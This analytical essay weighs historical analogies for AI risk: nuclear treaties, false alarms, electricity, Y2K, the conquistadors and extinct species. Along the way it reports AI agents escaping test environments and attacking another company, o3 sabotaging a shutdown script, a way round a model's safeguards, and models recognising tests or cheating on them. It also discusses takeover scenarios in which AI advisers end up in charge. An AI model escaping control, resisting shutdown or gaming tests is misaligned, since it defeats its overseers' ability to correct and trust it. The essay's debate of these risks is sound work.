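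Copying matters most once a dangerous model exists. Inspectors can confiscate stolen plutonium, but if they find illegal model weights, they can't tell how many other copies exist. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, accept that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models at the training stage, though this can't recall models already published. If someone had already trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, they say, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

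Companies own most frontier AI, and the Foreign Affairs essay points out that they move faster than governments can regulate them. Daalder thinks governments should own the most powerful AI, as they do nuclear weapons. He even suggests that Anthropic sell itself to the European Union, though he admits the idea sounds outlandish. Such a sale would place no new limits on other AI companies.

American nuclear history supports a milder remedy. In 1946 Congress made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country, but in 1964 it allowed private ownership under licence. Companies run most American reactors today, and the regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each plant. Private ownership therefore does not prevent inspection if a government is willing to inspect. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), a podcast discussion, concludes that governing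 AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic governance would also have to come first, because a government cannot declare its data centres to anyone else if it does not know what is in them.

Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI is a general-purpose technology, and this objection is stronger. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while companies can use AI almost anywhere. Even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's military position, but an AI model that is a year out of date is usually only somewhat worse. Horowitz and Kahn would rather extend the work of bodies that already set standards for aviation, telecommunications and medicines.

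For most AI that seems right, and Scher and colleagues do not really disagree. They would let people keep using existing models and would make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. They want nuclear-style controls for a machine that could kill everyone. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its owner a lasting, all-or-nothing advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Anyone who agrees with them will find the sacrifices required by the draft absurd. Most members of the NPT gave up a weapon they had no firm plan to build and gained help with power stations, whereas members of an AI halt would give up the next generation of a product that their businesses want to buy.

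### How much of the credit belongs to the treaty

International nuclear controls get credit for some restraint that had other causes. The Foreign Affairs essay describes how South Korea and Taiwan dropped their early bomb programmes under heavy American pressure, which combined promises of protection and trade with a threat to end military support. Sweden and Switzerland gave up on the bomb because of its cost, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to withstand the pressure and acquire it. China and France, two of the five states that the NPT favours most, did not join until 1992.

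The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, which is too simple in Iraq's case. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but much of the secret programme that inspectors found ten years later dates from after the attack. The strike destroyed a site that inspectors could visit, and Iraq then moved on to work that nobody was inspecting. This example is awkward for MIRI's proposal, which would allow its coalition to use force against data centres.

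Defenders of the NPT can reply that pressure and inspection worked together. The United States could put pressure on Taiwan because it had some idea of what Taiwanese scientists were doing, and a government finds it easier to give up nuclear weapons if inspectors assure it that its neighbours have done the same. Nobody can test how much difference the treaty made. But if superpower pressure accounts for much of the restraint, the precedent is weakest for the United States and China, the countries an AI treaty most needs to restrain. The United States could threaten to abandon South Korea, but no country has comparable leverage over both the United States and China, so each would have to be restrained by the other or by its own fear of the technology.

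That fear is not yet widespread. The Foreign Affairs essay notes that when AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments, the news alarmed Washington but did not affect most people's lives. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

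Scher and colleagues also set a much higher standard than the nuclear system has met. The world has lived with nine nuclear states, and one more would be dangerous but probably survivable. They consider a single superintelligence, built by anyone outside their agreement, as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after the NPT came into force, and by MIRI's standard an AI treaty with that record would have failed with the first of them.

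## The case that comparisons with past catastrophes overstate the danger

MIRI's treaty makes sense only if a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a nuclear war. Many people who study technology think nobody has shown this, and that comparisons with wars and bombs make an unproven danger feel familiar. They disagree about what to compare AI with instead. James Lewis, a security analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the warnings about AI with earlier warnings that proved false. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Two Stanford researchers, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, keep the nuclear comparison but focus on the bomb's slow after-effects rather than the bomb itself.

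### Lewis's list of false alarms

In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, Lewis calls the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "nonsense with no basis in fact" and the latest in a series of mistaken panics. In 1964 The New Republic wrote that the world had entered an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. Writers in the early 1970s thought the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, but it now has 8 billion. Lewis also lists peak oil, the energy crisis, the zombie apocalypse and a pundit's 2019 warning that a new pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. He puts the toll of Covid-19 at 7 million over three years.

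Lewis makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers a real threat to humanity's existence because thousands of them could reach their targets in less than 40 minutes. He thinks this threat explains the false alarms. After 1945, films from *On the Beach* to *Godzilla* taught audiences to expect that science would run out of control, and people now fit AI into the same story. Lewis therefore sees the memory of the bomb as a cause of the fear of AI, but not as evidence that the fear is justified.

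Some of his examples are weaker than he suggests. The figure of seven million counts only the Covid deaths that governments confirmed. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone, so the pundit of 2019 was not far off. Peak oil is also hard to judge. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970. It did, and production stayed below that peak for more than four decades, until fracking pushed it higher.

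Lewis wrote before the AI incidents of 2026. His colleague Navin Girishankar takes AI more seriously in *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*, a CSIS newsletter from mid-2026. He acknowledges that frontier models can now exploit previously unknown software flaws and that voluntary rules have failed to deal with this. But he thinks AI "percolates" unevenly through the economy rather than flooding it, as both optimists and pessimists expect. His position is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Lewis's.

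### Electricity as the source case

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades. "Normal" does not mean unimportant here, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They consider superintelligence, as it is usually described, incoherent.

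Some people who think these comparisons overstate the danger expect AI to bring slow change, because an invention has to pass through several stages before it matters. Researchers discover a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and then whole industries reorganise, which takes longest. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about a twentieth of the power in American factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came in the 1920s, once owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

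Predictions about AI have often skipped these stages. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, interviewer Yascha Mounk recalls a Silicon Valley figure who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Mounk also objects that something on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. The same could be said of industrialisation, which made people richer but also supplied the machine guns and poison gas of the First World War.

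Narayanan has kept the framework through the rapid progress of 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds unless and until there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will look for early signs of such a break. They are optimistic because they expect people and organisations to change slowly, even as AI's abilities keep improving quickly.

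Slow adoption does little to protect against an attack, however, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2026). They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and accepted their account of jobs but not of safety. They argue that the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and that governments should invest in resilience so that society can absorb the attacks it fails to prevent.

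That is a separate argument, and the history of electricity does not support it. That history also does not help with loss of control, because an AI agent that breaks out of a test does not have to wait for factories to be rebuilt. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* recommends saying only that some aspect of AI is like something else. By that standard, the spread of AI through offices may well be like the spread of electricity, but hacking by AI needs another comparison.

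### Nuclear winter in place of nuclear war

Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war might rise into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail even in countries far from the fighting. Scientists named this effect nuclear winter in 1983 and have argued about its severity ever since. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack argue that harm from AI would resemble nuclear winter more than the explosions. They think the 2023 extinction statement revived an early Cold War picture of nuclear danger as a single sudden event. AI is already doing damage by spreading disinformation, polarising people and flooding politics with fake media. They also fear that all-or-nothing thinking will make an AI arms race more dangerous, as it did with nuclear weapons.

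The comparison with nuclear war suggests that the danger from AI is slower and less certain, but no smaller. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that a war between America and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly and more than 5 billion through famine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a similar process for AI, in which local disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock makes them fail together. The paper treats this as a route to existential catastrophe, alongside the sudden takeover that most writers have in mind.

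The comparison with nuclear winter also has a gap, because nobody has traced, step by step, how fake videos would lead to the collapse of civilisation. Physicists can trace nuclear winter from fire to soot to cold, although they disagree about the quantities. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, more than two years after the article, was also closer to a sudden strike than to a slow loss of trust.

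Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm call AI's plausible dangers "catastrophic, not existential" in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They cite a 2025 RAND study which found that a nuclear war started with AI's help could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, but that there are too few warheads to kill everyone. They also note that every high-profile incident so far happened in testing, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its products. They liken such tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which push a machine to its limits to find where it fails. But test flights are supposed to stay away from other people, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

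### What a war or a bomb adds to the picture

People who fear AI often find it hard to describe what they are afraid of. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives, admitted that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). A comparison with a war or a bomb fills that gap with familiar details, including some that nobody has shown to be true of AI.

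An analogy can make a disputed danger seem certain. Kluth compares the AI race to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, and writes that a crash could mean extinction. The drivers know what a collision would do to them, but people disagree about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Anyone who accepts the comparison has already assumed that it would.

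Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can also make the danger seem as sudden as a missile attack. Cold War leaders had to plan for missiles that would land within the hour, and an official who thinks of AI in the same way will want the power to act as quickly. Yet even people who expect superintelligence soon usually think it is years away. An AI takeover might still be fast once it began, but that forecast needs evidence beyond the comparison with nuclear weapons.

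War analogies also imply an enemy, and in Washington the obvious candidate is China. According to Transformer, the day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". A think-tank researcher quoted in the same article calls it an open secret that anyone can get a proposal through by attaching the word China to it. For people whose main fear is that AI will escape everybody's control, the focus on China is a distraction that their own wartime language makes more likely.

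None of this shows that AI is safe. Without the certainty, speed and enemy borrowed from past catastrophes, the case for danger rests on whatever direct evidence there is about AI systems, and that evidence may be frightening enough.

### Emergency powers and the firms already in front

An exaggerated comparison also does harm if governments act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, falls on people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. MIRI's draft treaty clearly has the first two features, but would not have the third if the US Senate ratified it.

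They also think restrictions on AI would have to keep growing. Nuclear controls could rely on a scarce material, whereas rivals can match a leading AI model within months. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore have to restrict freely downloadable models, then license access to others, and perhaps limit where researchers can travel. Scher and colleagues would answer that their treaty acts earlier, by controlling chips and training. But they would also ban some research, so the worry about growing restrictions applies to their plan too.

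Something like this has already happened in the United States. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told White House officials in June 2026 about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model, and the White House put export controls on Fable and its sister model Mythos. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that officials gave little or no justification, and that the vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force has since said such controls would probably be used again on a company that does not "cooperate".

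State governors might go further, because many state laws let them suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property after declaring an emergency. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* reports that Michigan's governor used a 1945 law to keep extending Covid emergency declarations until the state's supreme court struck the law down. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days, also after the fact. The essay proposes that legislatures define an AI emergency in advance, which is sensible whether the danger is large or small. It does not deny that such an emergency could happen.

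Fear of AI can also protect the leading companies from competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, objects to Amodei's proposal that the government exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow down. In *Slippery slop*, she compares this with the self-regulation that Meta began around 2018, which she thinks was meant to hold off government scrutiny. An agreed slowdown might also preserve the companies' ranking at the time of the agreement. Khan still wants mandatory testing and the breakup of the biggest firms, and she doesn't conclude that AI is harmless.

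A company's interest in a comparison is only a reason to check it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, and Coxon gave up his job. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports both cases and still argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, because journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. That may explain why audiences believe the warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

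### Putting a number on false alarms

How much a government should pay to prevent a disaster depends partly on how likely the disaster is, and Lewis offers his list as evidence that this one is not likely at all. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that turns a record like this into a probability. Suppose that alarms come true with some fixed but unknown chance, and that every value of it from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible before anyone looks at the record. If *s* alarms out of *n* came true, the chance that the next one does is

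(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Lewis names eight alarms and counts all of them as false, so the rule gives 10 per cent. That is awkward for him because Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, caused an outcry in September 2026 by putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. To get down to 1 per cent, Lewis would need 98 false alarms and no true ones.

The answer also changes if duplicate entries are merged and frivolous ones removed. Three of the eight entries (famine, the limit of 4 billion people and the population bomb) are the same alarm, and no serious forecaster predicted zombies, so five entries remain. If the pandemic warning counts as correct, the result is 2/7, or 29 per cent.

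It moves much further with a different reference class, the group of past cases that one treats as similar to the present one.

| Reference class | Record | What the rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's eight alarms | 0 of 8 came true | 10% that the next alarm is right |
| The same list, tidied | 1 of 5 came true | 29% that the next alarm is right |
| Technologies that could kill everyone (by Lewis's count, only nuclear weapons) | 0 of 1 has done so | 33% that the next one does |
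| Other human species whose lands *Homo sapiens* entered (Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis*) | 3 of 3 died out | 80% that the next species in that position does |
| Years since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 0 of about 300,000 brought extinction | 0.003% for the next ten years |

The last row uses the formula *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) for the chance of at least one extinction in the next *m* years after *n* safe ones, which gives 10/300,011. Every row is open to objection. An alarm can be right about something much less serious than extinction. The Neanderthals may have died out for reasons largely unrelated to their cleverer neighbours. And a safe year in the Stone Age is no evidence about AI, because AI did not exist then. To use the rule, one must first decide what AI resembles, but the record of false alarms was supposed to help with that decision.

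*At a glance*, a list of essays by Narayanan and Kapoor, includes one from July 2024 titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The table supports that claim. But if nobody can calculate the chance of catastrophe, no calculation can show that it is negligible, and Lewis's confidence has no better basis than Hubinger's.

### Why some alarms leave no record of success

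If a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Survivors will find that every such forecast failed, whether the risks their ancestors ran were tiny or enormous, so the failures give them little reason to think the risks were small. Some philosophers, however, argue that survival is at least some evidence of low risk, because people are more likely to survive when the risk is low.

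Lewis can reply that most of his examples were not about extinction. If the famines predicted in the 1960s had happened, many people would have survived to see that the forecasts were right. The failure of those forecasts therefore does count against forecasters, but only as evidence of how well people predict food supplies.

Other predicted disasters may not have happened because people acted on the warnings. Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) suggests that readers may notice "shades of Y2K" in Amodei's warnings. Y2K, the Year 2000 computer problem, arose because programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so a computer might take 1 January 2000 for 1 January 1900. Governments and companies around the world spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. When the day came, the lights stayed on and aircraft kept flying. Some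 systems did fail, including a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin think much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet they had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries depended less on computers and used software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. Both sides may be partly right, since a bank could not risk losing its records but a small office could have waited to see what broke.

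It is unclear whether a list like Lewis's should count Y2K as a false alarm, because nothing terrible happened, or as a true one, because the fault was real. The ozone layer, which governments protected by treaty, raises the same question. The population bomb is a better example for Lewis. Improved wheat and rice did prevent famines, but plant breeders had been working on them since the 1940s, and India had a record wheat harvest in 1968, the year Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*.

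Y2K was also easy to check for, unlike the danger people fear from AI. An engineer could set a computer's clock forward, watch the program fail and fix it, and everyone knew the deadline. Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, and researchers do not agree on how to make one safe.

### What would show that AI is a normal technology

People who fear a sudden jump in AI's abilities also expect things to look fairly normal until the jump, so years without a catastrophe will not settle the argument. Events that the two sides predict differently would be more useful evidence.

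AI research is the best place to test the comparison with electricity. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts more weight on how much code the company's engineers ship, which is now eight times as much per quarter as their 2021 to 2025 average. Anthropic agrees that AI can't yet design its own successor without people. The comparison with electricity will look much stronger if reviewers keep rejecting such papers through several more generations of models. If reviewers start accepting them, and new models arrive faster with fewer people involved, that will meet Narayanan's own condition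 for abandoning the comparison.

Economic figures are a weaker test of the sceptics' view than security records. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in May 2026 that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent, as they would expect. But people who fear loss of control could expect the same figures, since an AI might escape before it had changed the economy much. Security records would support the sceptics if AI systems misbehaved only in tests with the safeguards off, and if defenders used the same systems to repair flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. A serious attack by an ordinary commercial product with its safeguards on would be strong evidence against them.

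Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's view would gain support if AI's worst effects built up through elections, markets and public trust, with no single event that people could call the start. Lewis's view is the hardest to test. He writes that the question is not whether people who warn about AI are right, "since they are not", and he names no evidence short of a catastrophe that would change his mind.

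## The case that comparisons with weapons and wars understate the danger

Des Browne thinks the bomb is too mild a comparison for AI, while Lewis thinks memories of the bomb make people too afraid of AI. Browne was Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008 and has worked for years on nuclear disarmament. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an essay for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, he writes that AI scientists are warning of a greater threat than the one the world saw in 1945. He describes a nuclear weapon as "ultimately an instrument rather than an agent". It cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, and he expects a superintelligence to do all three.

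People who share Browne's view tend to compare AI with conquerors, or with the first humans to reach a new continent. These comparisons fit their fear better than comparisons with weapons do, but they require more assumptions about an AI's goals.

### Bombs, tyrants and agents

A tool does nothing until somebody uses it, whereas an agent pursues goals and changes its plans when it meets an obstacle. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. Even the doomsday machine imagined during the Cold War, which would have fired by itself, was a simple object with no goals of its own. The owner of a superintelligence would have to control the machine as well as the people around it.

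Since the 1960s, many American nuclear weapons have had locks that open only with a code. The lock has to stop a thief, but the bomb itself doesn't try to defeat it. An AI might look for a flaw in its own safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke out of their test environment.

War comparisons at least involve an enemy who plans, but a human enemy has weaknesses that a superintelligence might not. Hitler needed millions of soldiers and officials to obey him, and in July 1944 some of his own officers nearly killed him. His armies ran short of fuel, and his regime outlived him by about a week. A superintelligence could run as many copies on different computers, so destroying one would not stop it. It would not age, which is also why some people fear that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. If robots could run its power stations and factories, it would not need human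 followers.

Today's AI depends on people more than Hitler did, because it stops working when technicians stop maintaining the data centres. Its developers can also copy it, alter it and test it in thousands of invented situations, which nobody could do with Hitler. The claim that AI is worse than a tyrant therefore applies to a later stage, when AI could operate without human workers or had hidden copies of itself.

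The evidence for Browne's three abilities is uneven. Any software can be copied, and AI already helps to write its successors, though not yet without people. On shutdown, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Resisting a determined government would be much harder, but bombs have shown no comparable behavior.

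### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

Browne's own example of a risk that scientists handled properly is the fear that the first atomic bomb would burn up the atmosphere. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility as early as 1942. He wondered whether the heat of the explosion might fuse light nuclei in air and water, releasing enough energy to keep the reaction spreading. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a later remark by Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, who was horrified by the idea. He said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. For Compton, this danger would have been a reason to drop out of the race with Germany.

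After Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Hans Bethe soon concluded that it could not. Teller and Emil Konopinski also worked on the problem during the war, but their fullest surviving account, written with Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. The wartime reasoning may have been less complete.

The three physicists concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. At a high enough temperature, two nitrogen nuclei can collide hard enough to react, and the energy they release heats the nuclei around them. But the hot air also loses energy. Its electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei, and most of that radiation escapes, because air is very transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if there is some temperature at which it produces energy faster than the radiation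 carries it away. The physicists therefore calculated a safety factor:

*S* = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

The air could burn only if *S* fell below 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed something close to the worst case, treating each nucleus as a target about 16 times larger than the largest measured in experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen. Even then, *S* fell only to about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than an exploding fission bomb. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have to fill more than 1,000 cubic metres, whereas the one in the first test was a ball about a metre and a half across. In such a large fireball, escaping light would also take extra energy from the electrons, raising *S* further.

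Physicists could use known physics to settle whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because the question involved only a few quantities. They could put an upper limit on the ones they had not measured, since a nucleus has a certain size and a reaction can release only so much energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still asked for further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979, two physicists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, calculated what igniting the oceans would require. The water would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and the bomb would have to be 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

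Weapons physicists did make serious mistakes elsewhere. They expected Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Such calculations are reliable only if they include every process that matters.

Nobody can calculate *S* for a superintelligence. That would require a measure of how far an AI's aims differ from what its developers intended, a law that predicts those aims from its training, and an upper limit on what it could do. Developers know every number in a model but cannot reliably infer its goals from them. Testing its behaviour may not reveal those goals either, because a more capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it ended.

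Browne concludes that the world has no way to control a superintelligence and should therefore ban it. On its own, the missing calculation supports only the weaker claim that nobody knows how large the risk is. Governments allow new drugs without a proof from physics that they are safe, because a trial that goes wrong harms a limited number of people. Browne's case for a ban is strong if the first failure of a superintelligence could harm everybody, and much weaker if developers could learn from smaller failures first.

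### How few Spaniards conquered Mexico and Peru

People who fear an AI takeover often compare it to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, which, unlike a fire in the atmosphere, involved an opponent that could plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later resigned from OpenAI, made the comparison in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was replying to Paul Christiano and others who thought that nobody could take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined.

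Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor at their first meeting. Kokotajlo's third conqueror is Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. From 1506 he captured ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannons than he did.

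In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that these men won with somewhat better technology, better strategy and more experience of dealing with strangers. None of them had an unbeatable weapon. Their guns were slow to reload, and he adds that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage over people.

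The record of the conquest supports part of this. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men in one night. When he attacked again the following year, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 50,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies, so Spaniards made up at most about 2 per cent of the army. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. They also carried supplies, did the heavy labour and, as HistoryNet notes, fed the Spaniards throughout the campaign.

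The story that a handful of Spaniards conquered Mexico survives partly because the conquistadors told it. They wrote to the crown to claim rewards, and according to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* they deliberately understated the native forces fighting alongside them. The Tlaxcalans made their own record, in which they rescue Cortés during the siege of Tenochtitlan.

Disease also helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had just driven Cortés out, along with many people on both sides. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons were fighting a civil war over the succession. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected that disease explained these conquests better than technology or strategy, and noted that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century.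 Kokotajlo at first conceded that a small force might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this after reading three histories. He argues that Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease.

But Albuquerque's career fits Barnett's view at least as well. With no epidemic to help him, he captured a string of ports but never conquered the empires behind them. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, so Muslim merchants could keep trading through the Red Sea.

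The conquests took longer than the famous dates suggest. Cortés needed 28 months to take one city. The Spanish did not conquer the last Inca state until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, and one Maya kingdom in Guatemala held out until 1697. In southern Chile the Mapuche drove the Spanish out around 1600 and stayed independent for more than two centuries. Kokotajlo also mentions perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered the Americas, found little and starved.

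| What helped the Spaniards | Whether AI might have it |
|---|---|
| Local allies | Probably. Companies and governments already compete to use it |
| Diseases that mostly spared them | Partly. No germ can infect an AI, but it would have to make or obtain one that killed people |
| Better weapons | Perhaps. The evidence so far is mainly about hacking |
| Experience of earlier conquests | It has none of its own, but it has learned from accounts of other people's |
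| A home the enemy could not attack | No. Its data centres are within reach of governments |
| Opponents who had never heard of them | No. People have written about AI takeovers for decades |

The role of allies is the most useful lesson here. Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". For AI, he imagines a war in which only one side has AI advisers. That side wins, but by the end the advisers are in charge. Tlaxcala's leaders had good reasons to help Cortés against an old enemy, and their people kept special privileges under Spanish rule, but they became subjects of a foreign king.

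The Modern War Institute's essay quotes a report that draws a different lesson from the same conquest. The report compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, which implies that a country should race to get it first. But if the AI is Cortés, the country is more like Tlaxcala, which allied with him, and should be wary of its ally. Which comparison fits depends on whether a government could control its own superintelligence, and that can't be inferred from the history of the conquest.

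### Displaced animals and expected aliens

The Aztecs have living descendants, but many of the species that humans displaced are extinct. The moa, large flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of people reaching New Zealand. The hunters didn't hate the moa and probably never decided to exterminate them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a related worry, which he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas survive only if humans allow it, because humans are more intelligent, and people could end up in the same position with AI.

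The share of species that die out when a much more capable one appears depends heavily on which animals one counts. Looking only at the moa makes the danger seem far greater than counting every mammal does. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several estimates of this share, including for large animals after humans arrived and island birds after mammals invaded. They range from zero to 67 per cent, with a weighted average of about 7 per cent. An alternative average that gives extreme values less influence is about 0.5 per cent.

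Intelligence may not be the cause either. Rats and snakes have wiped out island birds without being especially clever, because the birds had evolved without such predators. Some less intelligent species have also multiplied under humans, including dogs and chickens, though factory-farmed chickens live in poor conditions. The comparison best supports the point that a powerful species can destroy another just by using the land for something else. Its main weakness is that gorillas did not design humans and could not test them first.

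Russell also compares the arrival of superintelligence to contact with a more advanced civilisation. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines aliens emailing humanity to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply. The story works as an argument for preparing early, since nobody would wait to learn whether the aliens were friendly before starting to plan. But it is not evidence of how aliens or AI would behave, because no such contact has ever happened. AI is also less foreign than aliens would be, because it learns from human writing. Its developers can decide whether to build it at all, and can examine it before they release it.

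### Miller's precedents for thirteen risks

The fullest attempt to find historical cases for these fears is *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), which the economist James Miller wrote with extensive help from AI. It divides the danger into thirteen risks and gives examples of each. Miller uses Cortés and Pizarro as examples of takeover by a stronger party. His example of machines acting too fast for people to intervene is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. For systems that learn to deceive their inspectors, he uses Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them.

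Using several precedents instead of a single comparison lets a reader reject one and keep the rest. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, cheated on emissions tests because passing was worth more to the company than clean exhaust, and AI developers also reward models for passing tests. A reader who doubts that AI could ever resemble Cortés can still take seriously the risk that models will cheat on tests.

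Miller's choice of examples is less reliable. Readers of a copy posted on a forum complained that he leaves out successful defences. Bodies fight off most parasites, for example, and few governments are controlled by their own guards. Miller also tells the story of a Soviet factory that met its target by making a few gigantic nails, which one reader traced to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*.

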